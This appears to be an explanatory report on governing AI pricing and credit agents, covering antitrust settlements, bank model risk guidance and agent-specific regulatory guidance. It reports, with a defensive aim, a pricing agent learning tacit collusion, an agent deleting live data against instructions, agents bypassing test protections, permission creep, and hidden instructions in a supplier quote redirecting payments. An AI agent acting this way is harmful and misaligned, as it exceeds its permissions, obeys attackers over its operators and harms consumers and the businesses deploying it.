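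The retailer should ask about its agent's training data separately from its live inputs. Suppose the agent reads only public prices when it sets the price of a kettle, but the vendor trained it last week on a rival's planned promotions. An audit of the live inputs would find nothing wrong, yet the agent's prices might still reflect the rival's plans. The 12-month rule reduces this risk because old data are less useful for predicting what a competitor will do next.

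Several other terms deal with features that can push rents upwards:

- RealPage can offer automatic acceptance of its recommendations only if each user sets its own limits.
- Limits on how far a recommended rent can move from the previous day's have to be the same in both directions. If software could raise a price by 5% a day but cut it by only 1%, it would need about five days to reverse a single day's increase.
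- RealPage can't reward customers for accepting its recommendations or make it harder to reject them.
- Its user meetings can't include discussion of pricing strategies or of market trends based on non-public data.

The settlement doesn't ban automated pricing. The retailer can check its own agent for most of these features by reading the settings, but verifying the data terms takes much more access. A monitor chosen by the Department and appointed by the court will serve for three years and can inspect RealPage's code, interview its staff and obtain documents showing how it trains its models and generates prices. Ordinary customers don't have those powers, so the retailer can't reasonably be expected to verify as much as the monitor can.

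The judgment against Greystar, a large apartment manager that used RealPage's software, is a better guide to what a deployer can do. The *Final Judgment* (US District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, 2026), entered in March, generally prohibits Greystar from using pricing software that uses or was trained on other owners' non-public data, except for products that comply with the RealPage judgment. To use another vendor's commercial product, Greystar must give the Department 30 days' notice and obtain the vendor's certification that the product complies.

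A certificate doesn't let Greystar see the data, and a careless vendor could sign one without checking. But the vendor has to give a definite answer and sign it. The retailer's contract could include the same promise and require the vendor to update it whenever the data or the model changes.

A similar settlement with the landlord Willow Bridge, which the Department of Justice proposed in July 2026, adds an annual compliance audit. Although the case is about software, the Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) lists only people in the audit's minimum scope, which consists of employees involved in revenue management and at least 12 randomly selected property staff each year.

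These settlements bind only the companies that signed them. A federal court has allowed a group of state attorneys general to continue their own case against RealPage and three landlords, Morrison Foerster reports. Outside housing, the Department settled in May 2026 with Agri Stats, an analytics firm whose reports contained price, output and cost information, according to Cooley's *Navigating Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Software* (2026).

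Private lawsuits show which facts could make using a shared pricing tool look like an agreement. In July 2026 the Third Circuit, a US appeals court, revived a case against Atlantic City hotels that used the same pricing platform. The court found it sufficient to allege that the hotels gave the platform current non-public data, understood that their competitors did the same, and followed its recommendations at a very high rate. Other courts have dismissed similar claims where they saw no agreement among the competitors themselves. A different appeals court rejected one such claim involving hotels in 2025.

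When an agent sets prices without approval, every price it recommends takes effect. The retailer therefore can't show that it often rejected the recommendations, as a hotel with a sceptical revenue manager could. Its best protection is to make sure the first two allegations would be false.

### State laws and the UK hotels case

California and New York have passed laws aimed at shared pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and separately prohibits coercing anyone into adopting the price such an algorithm recommends. The definition covers technology that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price, and it isn't expressly limited to confidential data.

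An agent that reads public prices could therefore meet the definition if the retailer sells in California and a rival uses the same vendor. That alone wouldn't break the law, since a claimant would still need to show an agreement or coercion. But AB 325 makes it easier for a case to get past its first stage, because the complaint doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

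New York's law is stricter but covers only rental housing, so it doesn't apply to the retailer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S.7882 in October 2025 (Morgan Lewis, 2026), and it took effect that December. It targets landlords who set rents using software that collects data from several owners, analyses them and recommends prices. A landlord can be liable for doing this knowingly or with reckless disregard, so it is risky not to ask the vendor what its software does.

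The UK hotels investigation will test how far the CMA's warnings about shared data reach. The CMA's *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026) dates the opening of the case to 24 February 2026, a week before the public announcement, and schedules initial information gathering through August. Opening an investigation doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. CoStar and IHG said they would cooperate, according to Reuters' *UK watchdog probing Hilton, IHG, Marriott, CoStar for data sharing* (2026).

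Competitors could share information through a data analytics tool even if the tool doesn't set prices. The retailer should therefore review its market reports and benchmarking services as well as its pricing agent. The pricing agent's vendor could truthfully certify that its own product contains no competitor data even if the agent reads a rival's confidential sales figures supplied by one of those services.

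### When no one has communicated

Suppose the retailer does everything described so far. Its staff have never discussed prices with a rival, its data are clean and neither rival uses its vendor. Its agent has still learned that whenever it prices a kettle below $30, a rival's agent matches the cut within the hour, so the agent has stopped cutting the price.

Most of the compliance program would miss this. A review of emails would find no contact, and an audit of the data would find only public prices. Employees would have nothing to report on the confidential reporting line. Leniency and whistleblower rewards have the same limitation, since both rely on somebody who knows about an agreement.

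The Department's question about monitoring AI covers the agent's decisions, but only for violations of antitrust law. Because collusion without communication may be lawful, a compliance officer could look at the $30 price and correctly record no violation. The Department also asks how quickly a company can correct AI decisions that are inconsistent with its "values", which is a broader standard. A retailer could decide it doesn't want prices like this, but it would have to work out for itself which prices to correct.

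The CMA's advice goes further, because stress tests might show that certain wording makes the agent avoid price cuts. A general instruction not to collude may have little effect, since the agent is only responding to public prices and may not treat that as collusion. The retailer could instead tell it to ignore possible retaliation by rivals. This targets the behaviour more directly but could cost the retailer profits that it may lawfully earn, so the compliance officer should expect resistance from the sales team.

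The program exists to prevent violations of the law, not high prices in general, so arguably none of this is a fault in it. But a rival's confidential data could also have produced the $30 price, so the retailer has good reason to check the vendor's data again.

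## Applying bank model risk guidance to an agent

An antitrust compliance program would not detect an agent that sets bad prices without breaking competition law. Banks use a broader practice, called model risk management, to find models that are wrong or misused, whether or not anyone has broken the law. An online retailer doesn't have to follow this practice, but it is the most developed example of how a business can rely on a model without being able to explain every output.

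### How banks came to rely on models they could not explain

Lenders have used statistical models to score borrowers for decades, often buying the scores from companies that keep their formulas secret. Bad scores can cost a bank a lot of money, so supervisors took an interest early. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, issued guidance on credit scoring models in 1997, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve published general guidance on models, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017.

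SR 11-7 called for banks to have models checked by people who hadn't built them, before and after the models went into use. It applied to banks of every size supervised by the OCC or the Federal Reserve, as the consultancy Management Solutions (2026) notes.

Banks can check a model they don't fully understand because a loan eventually has a clear result. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, so about 200 should default. If the borrowers default independently of each other, the number will fall between 172 and 228 about 95% of the time, so 260 defaults would be strong evidence against the model. In practice a recession makes many borrowers default together, so the bank could see the excess without looking inside the model but would still have to work out whether the economy or the model caused it.

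On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, published as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps most of the older ideas but gives banks more freedom in applying them.

### What SR 26-2 recommends

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that draws on theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into numerical estimates. A program that estimates a borrower's chance of default is a model. The word "complex" is new to the definition, which excludes simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them, such as a program that rejects every applicant under 18.

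How thoroughly a bank should check a model depends on the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, and a bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models that help it meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier. If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it may only need to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

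Materiality is separate from a model's inherent risk. Inherent risk rises with the model's complexity and number of assumptions, and also depends on the quality of its data. A bank should assess its models together as well as one at a time, because several may rely on the same data or assumptions and fail at once. The online retailer would face this risk if its pricing and purchasing agents ran on the same language model.

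The agencies also recommend effective challenge, which is critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. They need the expertise to find a fault, the independence to report it and the standing to have it fixed. At the retailer, a pricing manager whose bonus depends on the agent's profits has the expertise and the standing but not the independence. A junior analyst in the finance team may be independent but unable to get a profitable agent switched off. The agencies care more about how rigorous the review is than about how the reviewers are organised, so a small business could provide effective challenge without a separate department.

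Banks commonly keep an inventory of the models they use or are developing, with enough information to understand the models' risks individually and together. A similar inventory of agents would help a business avoid forgetting to review one. The retailer's entry for its pricing agent could record the agent's purpose, its owner, the vendor, the version of the underlying model, the data it reads, the limits on its prices and any known faults.

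Validation evaluates whether a model works as expected and what its limitations are. It has three parts:

| Part of validation | What the bank does | Example for a model that predicts default |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Assesses the design, assumptions, choice of data and developmental testing | Asks whether the model's data include a recession |
| Outcomes analysis | Compares outputs with what happened in the real world | Compares predicted defaults with actual defaults |
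| Ongoing monitoring | Checks whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change | Looks for a rise in applicants unlike those in the original data |

The agencies accept that it isn't always practical for a bank to assess a model's conceptual soundness by evaluating its theoretical construction. The bank can instead use interpretability measures or benchmark the model against others, so the approach can work for opaque models, at least in principle.

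Validation generally comes before a model's first use. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, the bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them and choose suitable controls, such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

### Models whose code the bank never sees

The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may refuse to give a bank its code, data or methodology, but say that the principles of model risk management still apply. The bank should understand the vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance. It should also use monitoring and outcomes analysis to check that the model is accurate, reliable and still fit for its purpose. The bank's own staff or an outside party can validate the model.

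A bank therefore doesn't need to reject a model because its code is secret, but it still has to check the model. It has to rely more on outcomes when it knows less about the design.

Bank model risk guidance works better for a vendor's credit score than for a vendor's agent. The vendor of a credit score can describe the borrowers in its data and what the score predicts, even if it keeps the formula secret. The vendor of an agent may not know what data went into the underlying language model, because another company trained it. The bank also needs to be told when that model changes, and would have to secure this by contract.

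The advice on customised products is easier to apply. If a vendor adapts a model to a bank's needs, the bank should document, justify and evaluate the adjustments. For an agent, the adjustments would include its written instructions, the software it can operate and the limits on its actions, all of which the bank can document.

### What the guidance leaves out

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking.

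The guidance is also not enforceable in itself, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not complying with it. But according to a footnote, they may still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices", that result from poor management of model risk. A bank can therefore organise its model inventory differently without penalty, but it can't use the guidance's optional status to defend reckless lending.

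Another footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI remains in scope. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that a bank's risk management and governance practices should still guide its choice of controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

A single product can have parts on both sides of this boundary. Suppose a conventional model estimates that a customer has a 2% chance of default, and an agent uses this number to set the customer's credit limit. SR 26-2 applies to the model but not to the agent, even though the agent commits the bank's money.

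The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* welcomes the removal of a framework that didn't suit language models but criticises the agencies for not replacing it. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule even though the agencies called it guidance. It predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test, monitor and challenge their agents, regardless of the footnote.

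Examiners do seem to be asking. In June 2026, The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, on the word of three unnamed sources, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening. Examiners also wanted to know:

- whether an AI tool could access or infer data beyond its authorised limits
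- whether the bank had a "kill switch", and who had the authority to intervene
- how the bank made sure that vendors and their subcontractors met its own standards
- how the bank would leave a vendor after a safety breach

Most of these questions are about control, and a bank can answer them without explaining any individual decision. Examiners were still collecting information at that point and hadn't restricted particular uses. By October they were also asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology and could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

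In April the agencies promised a formal request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Such requests impose no rules but often come before them. The request was still planned in June, and there appears to have been no public report of its release by early December.

In November 2026 the OCC filled part of the gap on its own by giving its examiners a framework for "Super Intelligence", its new term for AI (OCC, 2026). The framework mainly covers the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 excludes. The OCC suggests classifying a system by the potential consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has transferred to it and how closely people oversee it, with less weight on technical sophistication. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.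 This departs from SR 26-2, under which software that only follows fixed rules might not count as a model.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, stresses that the OCC's framework creates no new expectations for banks. The framework treats some principles of model risk management as a useful starting point for agents. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks if a system changes quickly, gives different answers to the same question or relies on a model that another company keeps updating.

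State supervisors have also acted, which matters for banks well below $30 billion. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

### How other countries draw the boundary

The UK, Canada and Singapore have not copied the US exclusion.

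| Guidance | Who it covers | Treatment of AI agents | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Excluded | Since April 2026 |
| UK: SS1/23 | Banks with approval to use internal models for capital requirements | No specific exclusion | Since May 2024 |
| Canada: E-23 | All federally regulated financial institutions | No specific exclusion, and AI methods can count as models | From May 2027 |
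| Singapore: AI risk management guidelines | All financial institutions | Covered, with more guidance possible | In phases from October 2027 to October 2028 |

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, defines a model more broadly than the US agencies do, because the output can be qualitative. A written recommendation from a language model could therefore count as a model's output even if it contains no estimate. The authority also expects a named senior manager to take responsibility for model risk management, so someone at the bank should always be accountable for the agent.

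Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions expressly includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. Its guideline applies to insurers as well as banks.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued separate guidelines for AI on 7 October 2026, and they apply to all forms of the technology (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). The authority expects clear accountability for AI risks, controls across a system's life cycle and management of the risks from third-party AI, all in proportion to the risk (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*). An institution is accountable for the AI in its services even if a third party developed or operates it (CNA, 2026, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*). The authority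 plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful. Singapore also has a framework for agents in all sectors.

Including agents in model risk guidance makes it clear that a bank has to manage their risks, but it doesn't make the usual checks suitable for them. The US agencies reasonably argued that methods designed for estimates may not suit systems that act.

### Validating a credit-limit agent

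Suppose a bank has 200,000 credit-card customers and buys an agent that reviews every account once a month. A conventional model estimates each customer's chance of default. A language model then reads this estimate, the customer's payment history and their messages to the bank, and raises or cuts the credit limit without anyone's approval.

**Conceptual soundness.** A reviewer can learn a lot without understanding the language model, starting with whether the estimate suits the decision. Lenders calculate the expected loss on an account by multiplying the chance of default, the amount the customer would owe and the share the bank would not recover. If a customer with a $5,000 limit has a 2% chance of defaulting within a year and would owe $4,000, of which the bank would lose 75%, the expected loss is 0.02 × $4,000 × 0.75, or $60 a year.

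Now the agent raises the limit to $10,000, and the customer would owe $8,000. If the chance of default stayed at 2%, the expected loss would be $120. With $100 a year in extra interest, the bank would be $40 better off. But a larger debt is harder to repay. If the chance of default rises to 3%, the expected loss is $180 and the bank is $20 worse off. The 2% estimate was correct for the old limit, but it became wrong when the agent used it to raise the limit. A reviewer could catch this error by checking whether the default model takes the new limit into account.

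The language model itself is harder to assess. The bank could benchmark the agent against a simple formula based on income and payment history, using 10,000 past accounts. If the two broadly agree on 9,500 of them, staff can concentrate on the other 500, though the comparison doesn't show which limit is better, and the formula may be wrong. The agent might also set a limit of $8,000 for an account on one run and $5,000 on the next, so the bank has to run each account several times to see how much the limits vary.

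A bank may also need more explanation than model risk guidance recommends. US credit law generally entitles customers to specific reasons when a lender cuts their limit, and a good benchmark result doesn't provide those reasons.

**Outcomes analysis.** The bank can compare the conventional model's estimates with actual defaults. It can't check the agent's credit limits this way because a limit isn't a prediction. A $10,000 limit can only be better or worse than another limit the bank could have set, and the bank never sees what would have happened at that other limit. If the agent cuts a customer's limit and the customer repays everything, the cut may have prevented a default or may have been unnecessary.

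The bank can get around this with an experiment. Suppose the agent wants to raise the limits of 20,000 customers, and the bank lets it do so for a randomly chosen half. After a year, 300 of the 10,000 customers with higher limits have defaulted, compared with 200 of the others. If customers default independently, the gap of 100 is more than four times its standard error of about 22, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The bank can then compare the cost of those defaults with the extra interest it earned. This works even if the bank can't tell how the agent makes its decisions, but it means withholding increases from 10,000 customers who might have been profitable.

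It also takes a year. If the vendor replaces the language model every four months, the agent will be moving to its fourth version by the time the bank has a year of results for the first. Those results are still useful if the versions behave similarly, but the bank would have to show that they do. Missed payments appear sooner than defaults, so the bank can use them as an early warning.

**Ongoing monitoring.** The bank can quickly see a change in the agent's decisions, such as a jump from raising 5% of limits each month to raising 12%. With a conventional model that stays fixed, the bank would look for a change in its customers. With an agent, the cause could also be a change the vendor made to the model. To tell the two apart, the bank can keep a set of 1,000 old accounts and run them through the agent again after each update. Since the accounts stay the same, a large increase in the share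 of limits raised would show that the agent has changed.

Some familiar warning signs become unreliable when the agent can affect them directly. Lenders often watch how much of their credit limit customers use. A customer who owes $4,000 on a $5,000 limit is using 80% of it. If the agent raises the limit to $10,000, the figure falls to 40% and the account looks safer, even though the customer owes the same amount. Customers can also affect these signs. If they discover that moving debt to another card just before the monthly review earns them a higher limit, a low balance will become a less reliable sign of low risk.

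Averages can also hide rare but expensive errors. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests monitoring both average performance and infrequent events that could cause serious harm. If the agent gave 20 of the 200,000 customers a limit of $100,000 by mistake, the average limit would rise by less than $10, but the bank would have offered them nearly $2 million in extra credit.

Since the evidence on defaults arrives so late, the bank will always be using a version of the agent that it hasn't fully validated. For models that a bank needs urgently, SR 26-2 advises restricting their use or monitoring them more closely, and it would make sense to apply that advice to the agent permanently. Without a restriction, an agent that raised every limit by $1,000 would offer customers another $200 million in a month. With a cap of $5 million a month on total increases, it could offer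 at most $60 million in the year before the first full results arrive.

The online retailer doesn't have to wait a year, because it can see within a day how many kettles it sold at each price. But it also can't reliably judge an action by its immediate result, because rivals react to prices just as borrowers react to limits. In the earlier two-shop example, cutting the kettle's price paid off on the first day and lost money on every later day, so a one-day test would have made the cut look profitable.

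## Following the guidance written for AI agents

The US agencies left AI agents out of their main guidance on bank models, and companies designed antitrust programs for people. Several governments have published guidance specifically on agents, most of it for businesses in any industry. It deals mainly with what an agent may do and who is in charge of it, and much less with whether the agent's estimates are accurate. Little of it is legally binding. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which imposes duties on deployers, but only for systems it classes as high-risk.

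### Singapore's four dimensions

The most detailed guidance is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which launched it in January and published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It covers agents that a business buys as well as those it builds. The framework is voluntary, but businesses remain legally accountable for their agents whether or not they follow it, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

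Its first dimension is assessing and limiting risks before launch. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (the actions its tools and permissions allow) from its autonomy (how freely it decides what to do). The online retailer's pricing agent has a lot of autonomy but a small action-space, because it can only change prices. Errors do more damage if an agent can see sensitive data, access external systems or take actions that are hard to undo. They become more likely as the task gets more complex. A vendor's agent adds risk if the retailer can't see much of how it works.

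It can be hard to judge whether an action is reversible. The retailer can correct a wrong price in seconds, but IMDA points out that a change is harder to undo once it has led to a contract or a sale. If the agent prices a kettle at $3 when it costs the retailer $20, and 40 people buy one before anybody notices, the retailer loses $680 by honouring the orders.

IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, and enforcing limits through access controls instead of written instructions wherever possible. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), includes the example of letting an agent reach only services on an approved list. Each agent should also have its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department, and no more authority than the person who authorises it, so a buyer with a $5,000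 spending limit shouldn't be able to authorise an agent to spend $50,000.

The framework includes a case study of Dayos, an automation company that replaced its own IT help desk with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and doesn't touch the remaining 10%. Every two weeks, a reviewer audits a sample of the requests the agent handled alone.

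The retailer could sort its price changes in the same way, for example by requiring approval for any change above 10%. But mistakes are easier to notice at Dayos, because an employee who asks for a new password will complain if the agent doesn't provide one, while a customer who sees an underpriced kettle will probably just buy it. The case study shows that a business can divide up the work this way, but it gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how well the division prevents mistakes.

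The second dimension is making people accountable. IMDA suggests dividing responsibility among senior managers, product teams, security staff and the employees who use the agent. A person should approve actions that are high-stakes or irreversible, such as payments, or unusual, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. Version 1.5 adds advice to track how often people overrule the agent and how long they take to respond, because people tend to trust a system too much once it has worked well for a while.

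When a business buys an agent from a vendor, IMDA advises it to set out obligations in the contract and ask what the agent can do and how it handles data. If the vendor doesn't offer adequate controls or logs, the business should look for another product, build its own or give the agent a narrower task. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, by default allows agents in vendors' software to act only within that software. MSD reasons that vendors test agents within their own products but may not have tested what happens when an agent acts across several companies' systems.

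The remaining two dimensions are technical controls and responsible use. Before launch, businesses should test whether an agent completes the whole task accurately, follows company policy and uses its tools correctly. They should then introduce it gradually, keep monitoring it and manage changes carefully, since a small change to a complex system can have a large effect. Employees need to know what the agent can do and keep their own skills, because someone would still have to price the retailer's 5,000 products if its vendor went offline for a week.

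IMDA also warns about tacit collusion between different companies' pricing agents. It adds that outcomes are harder to anticipate when agents from different organisations interact, especially if a business can't inspect the other agents.

### The CMA's consumer law guidance

The UK's consumer law guidance is also not binding in itself, but it is shorter and follows the law more closely. The CMA published it on 9 March 2026 and had listed no revisions by June.

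The CMA tells businesses to think first about what data an agent needs and how they will instruct it to respect customers' rights, avoid misleading people and obtain any consent the law requires. They should then test the agent and fix any problems before deploying it. The CMA mentions unit tests, which check one narrow behaviour at a time, and A/B tests, which compare two versions on separate groups. For the pricing agent, a unit test could check whether it advertises a reduction from a price the shop never charged. The retailer should run this test before any A/B test on real customers, because even a small A/B test could mislead the people in it.

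Once the agent is running, the business should regularly check that it delivers the right results, behaves as intended and complies with the law. The CMA's examples cover marketing, refunds, customer service and a service that recommends the cheapest deals. In each, someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews what the agent does. For instance, a reviewer of the refund agent would check that it applies the right time limits and pays the right amounts.

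The CMA also wants "a human in the loop, actively checking" that the agent makes correct decisions. Checking every decision would be too expensive for the retailer. At 30 seconds each, 20,000 price changes a day would take about 167 hours, or the full working day of 21 people. The examples of regular review suggest that the CMA would accept less, and IMDA says that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale. But the CMA doesn't specify how large a sample is enough, so the retailer has to choose a sample size and be able to defend it.

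When an agent causes a breach or possible breach, the business should act quickly, for example by refining the agent's prompts or workflows. Speed matters most if the agent reaches many people or vulnerable customers, so a fault in the agent that prices all 5,000 products calls for a faster response than a fault in a tool that drafts occasional letters.

### What UK regulators told firms in late 2026

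In the autumn UK regulators began looking at personal AI agents, which act for consumers. On 8 October the Information Commission's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, warned that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). The ICO had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute after reports that agents in tests had bypassed protections and reached external systems. It also opened a six-week call for evidence to help it write guidance and a statutory code. The code could matter more to deployers than the CMA's guidance, because UK courts must take the ICO's statutory codes into account where they are relevant.

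The members of the DRCF followed their October joint statement with a letter to ministers on 16 November, setting out what they expect of firms bringing personal agents to market. The DRCF published both the letter and a summary (DRCF, 2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) reports that the regulators want firms to approach them "early and openly" and complained that not all had done so.

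The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its own expectations on 24 November. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), a technology company could come under financial regulation if its agent arranges borrowing, facilitates payments or makes investment decisions for consumers. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits and has given examples of good and poor practice. The FCA is applying existing rules because it doesn't plan extra regulations for AI.

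In its statement on the launch of Meta's Muse, also on 24 November, the CMA said a supplier's description of an agent should match both how the agent works and the terms of the contract. Suppliers should explain what could happen if a customer gives the agent more access or autonomy, and make the agent easy for the customer to control. The terms shouldn't contain surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta changed its terms after discussions with the CMA.

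None of this directly governs the retailer's pricing agent, although it would apply if the retailer offered its customers a shopping agent. The retailer can still raise the same points with its own vendor by asking whether the agent works as advertised, what changes when the agent has more freedom, and who pays for its mistakes. As a business customer, the retailer has much less legal protection than a consumer, so it should get the answers written into the contract.

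Pricing agents may receive similar attention later. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) advises businesses that use them to have monitoring adequate for the risk and to expect regulators to eventually ask pointed questions.

### Security guidance from six agencies

An agent that follows consumer law can still do damage if an attacker takes control of it or it has access to systems it doesn't need. On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance called *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. It creates no new legal duties. According to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI* (2026), the agencies advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency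 until security standards mature.

This advice reduces efficiency, which is the main reason businesses adopt agents. But the efficiency lost in a phased launch can be small compared with the harm from the mistakes it avoids. If the retailer first let the agent price 50 products, the agent would make about 200 changes a day, and an error rate of 1% would produce two wrong prices a day instead of 200.

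The agencies also warn that agents can accumulate permissions. Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent only compares quotes, but a manager lets it make payments while a colleague is on holiday and forgets to reverse the change. An attacker who hides instructions in a supplier's quote might then be able to make the agent send money. To prevent this, the agencies recommend giving agents only the permissions they need, having staff regularly check the agents running against a register of authorised ones, and requiring human approval where errors are costly.

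Crowell & Moring describes a case in which a company's agent deleted live data while trying to fix a problem, despite instructions not to run destructive commands. This is one founder's account, but it supports the preference for limits the agent can't override.

The agencies are also concerned that incomplete records make it hard to work out why an agent acted or which component caused an incident. With a full log, a business could see that its pricing agent read a supplier's web page, called the pricing tool and set a price of $3. That would narrow the search for the cause considerably, but the business might still not know why the model responded to the page in that way. Security controls also don't address whether a price is competitive, so even a perfectly secure agent could hold the price of a kettle at $30.

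### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The duties that the EU's AI Act imposes on deployers depend on what they use a system for. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include several economic decisions about individuals but very few about products.

| Decision | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Assessing an individual's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud | Not under the credit category |
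| Assessing risk and setting prices for an individual's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Choosing whom to hire, promote or dismiss | Yes |
| Assessing a company's creditworthiness | Generally no |
| Setting retail prices | Generally no |
| Ordering stock or negotiating with suppliers | Generally no |

The credit-limit agent in the earlier banking example would almost certainly be high-risk if it assessed customers in the EU. The retailer's pricing agent would not be high-risk, even if it offered different customers different prices. If it did, a separate EU consumer rule would require the retailer to tell customers that an automated system had personalised the price.

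Article 26 sets out the main duties of a business that deploys a high-risk system:

- It has to use the system according to the provider's instructions.
- It has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- If it controls the input data, the data has to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.
- It has to monitor the system and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
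- If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it has to tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.
- It has to tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial services law. Breaches of Article 26 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small businesses.

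These duties depend heavily on the provider's instructions. The bank knows what to watch if the provider explains which customers the system works poorly for, but it could follow vague instructions exactly and still miss a serious fault. The Act deals with this partly by requiring the provider to describe the system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks.

A deployer can also become a provider without meaning to. Suppose the retailer sets up a general-purpose agent to decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. Under Article 25, this change of purpose could make the retailer the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have much heavier duties, including technical documentation and a formal assessment of whether the system complies.

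The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for Annex III uses such as credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in certain products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, start on 2 August 2028.

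### How the three sets of expectations compare

The table compares guidance on agents, including Article 26, with antitrust programs and bank model risk guidance.

| | Antitrust programs | Bank model risk guidance | Guidance on AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What to know before launch** | Where the data come from, where the outputs go and whether rivals use the tool | The model's purpose, design, data and limitations | What the agent can access and do, whether staff can undo it and who is responsible |
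| **What to test** | Whether the wording of a prompt makes collusive prices more likely | Whether the design is sound and the outputs are accurate | Whether the agent completes its task, obeys the law and company policy, and stays within its permissions |
| **What to monitor** | Pricing decisions and data flows, for possible violations | Accuracy, especially as customers, products and markets change | Actions, errors, unusual behaviour and the quality of human oversight |
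| **Who reviews** | Compliance staff who understand the tool | Objective experts who can get the model changed | People with relevant experience, and approvers for high-stakes actions |
| **Bought-in systems** | Get the facts about data and other clients from the vendor | Apply the same principles, and rely more on outcomes if the vendor withholds details | Remain responsible, and get disclosures and controls or narrow the task |
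| **What follows from failure** | Prosecution, fines or damages, which a good program may reduce | Restriction or correction of the model, and possible action over unsafe practices | Quick correction or suspension, and penalties under any law the agent broke |

Buying an agent doesn't relieve a business of responsibility under any of these approaches. Under each of them, a business should also know what the agent is for and what data it uses, check it more thoroughly when more is at stake, and give somebody the power to intervene. A retailer could therefore keep one inventory of agents and one set of logs for all three approaches.

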